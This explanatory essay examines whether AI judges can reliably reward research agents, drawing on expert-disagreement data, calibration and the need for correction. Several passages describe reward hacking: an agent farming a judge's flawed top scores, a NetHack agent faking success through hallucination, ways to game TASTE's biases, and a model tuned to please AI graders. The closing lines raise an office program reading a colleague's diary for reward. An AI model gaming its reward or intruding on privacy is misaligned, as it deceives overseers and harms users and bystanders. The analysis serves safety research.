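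Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, gave six models the research literature as of 2025 and had them write more than 90,000 proposals in four research areas. They scored each model by how closely its proposals matched what researchers published in 2026. The proposals roughly matched the directions researchers took but fell far short on specific approaches. The score is a good measure of whether a model can predict what researchers will do, but a flawed measure of judgement, because an excellent experiment nobody had thought of would score no better than a useless one nobody wanted. If laboratories trained agents on such a score, the agents would help produce the next year's literature and then be rewarded for matching it.

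*How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (2026) instead treats the claim that popularity measures taste as a hypothesis to test, and takes its correct answers from at least three experts for each comparison. This avoids only part of the problem, because most of the available experts in any field work on the questions that are popular at the time.

### When the experts disagree

Before discussion, the researchers in TASTE agreed with one another only 53% of the time, barely above chance. After discussion, agreement was clearly above chance only where a researcher felt strongly confident, and there it reached 68%. The 77% figure covers only the pairs that remained after Baig and colleagues also required a gap of two points between the scores. So most pairs of proposals had no reliable verdict for a model to learn.

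In the recorded discussions, 17% of the disagreements came from somebody misreading the proposal, and 9% from somebody not knowing about earlier work. A careful judge could correct both. Another 23% came from different expectations, for example about whether a technique would work in new situations, and only doing the research could settle those disagreements. In 21%, the researchers weighted importance, novelty and the chance of success differently.

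Disagreements of this last kind may have no right answer. If so, a judge that learns the average verdict would erase them without resolving them. Suppose six researchers in ten prefer a safe project and four prefer a risky one. A judge trained to predict the majority will pick the safe project every time, so an agent that follows it will never try a risky one, whereas four of the ten researchers would have. A judge that learned the whole spread of opinion would keep this variety, but *A Matter of Interest* found that models were mostly poor at this.

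### Pleasing the judge

A judge that does well in a test can still fail as a source of reward, because an agent in training looks for whatever the judge scores highest. Suppose a judge rates 10,000 kinds of observation and is right about all but ten, which are worthless but get the top score. A designer who checked 100 of the ratings at random would have about a 90% chance of finding no errors. An agent could find one of the ten and keep returning to it, or to slight variations of it, as the agent in Burda's maze kept changing the television channel.

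Motif reports a similar result from combining its reward with a task reward for finding the Oracle, a character in the *NetHack* dungeon. The agent learned to make its character hallucinate, which can make other monsters look like the Oracle, and the task reward counted this as a success. The agent exploited a flaw in the task reward rather than in the learned judge, but a judge that read only the game's messages could have made the same mistake.

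The biases in TASTE would be easy to exploit. An agent could raise its proposals' scores by restating the judge's question in every paragraph, or by choosing the order in which the judge reads the proposals, if it controlled that. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports a similar tendency in OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. He finds it very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what its user wanted. This is his impression from using the model, not a measurement.

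*A Matter of Interest* found that the models that agreed best with people about human-written problems were not reliably the ones that agreed best about problems written by language models. An agent that invents its own tasks, as in OMNI-EPIC, will mostly show its judge problems written by a language model, so testing the judge on human-written problems beforehand would be weak evidence of how well it will do.

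### What a good judge would need

A judge should be able to give reasons that people can check. Baig and colleagues showed models examples of earlier verdicts, asked for a short justification, and found that the models often relied on crude rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher tended to like. The score alone would not have revealed this. Stated reasons aren't always the real ones, but people can test them. If a judge says that the valve matters because a leak could flood the basement, the designer can move the valve to an empty shed and see whether the score falls.

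The judge should also be calibrated, meaning that when it is 80% sure, it is right about 80% of the time. A designer could then give the agent a smaller reward for verdicts that are nearly guesses. With a judge as weak as the ones in TASTE, most rewards would be small, which is better than giving the full reward for a verdict that is wrong two times in five. Asking the same judge many times would help if its errors were independent. The majority of 25 answers from a judge that is right 60% of the time would then be right about 85% of the time. But Fable 5 was wrong about most of the pairs that answered the same question, and with errors like that, more votes only increase the judge's confidence in the wrong answer.

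Finally, the people a verdict affects should be able to correct it. Models learn most from the people who write most, and ratings come from whoever the researchers recruit. TASTE's ten raters came from a research centre and a fellowship programme, and its creators warn that their views may not represent the field. Patients with a rare disease write few pages and cite no papers, so a judge trained on text or citations would give their questions a low score. If the patients could challenge the score, and the designer retrained the judge on their objections, the mistake would at least not last.

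The office program's judge would also need correction from the colleague with the diary. A language model might well conclude, correctly, that a colleague's illness matters a great deal. It would then reward the program more for reading the diary than for reading the directory, unless the colleague could stop it.
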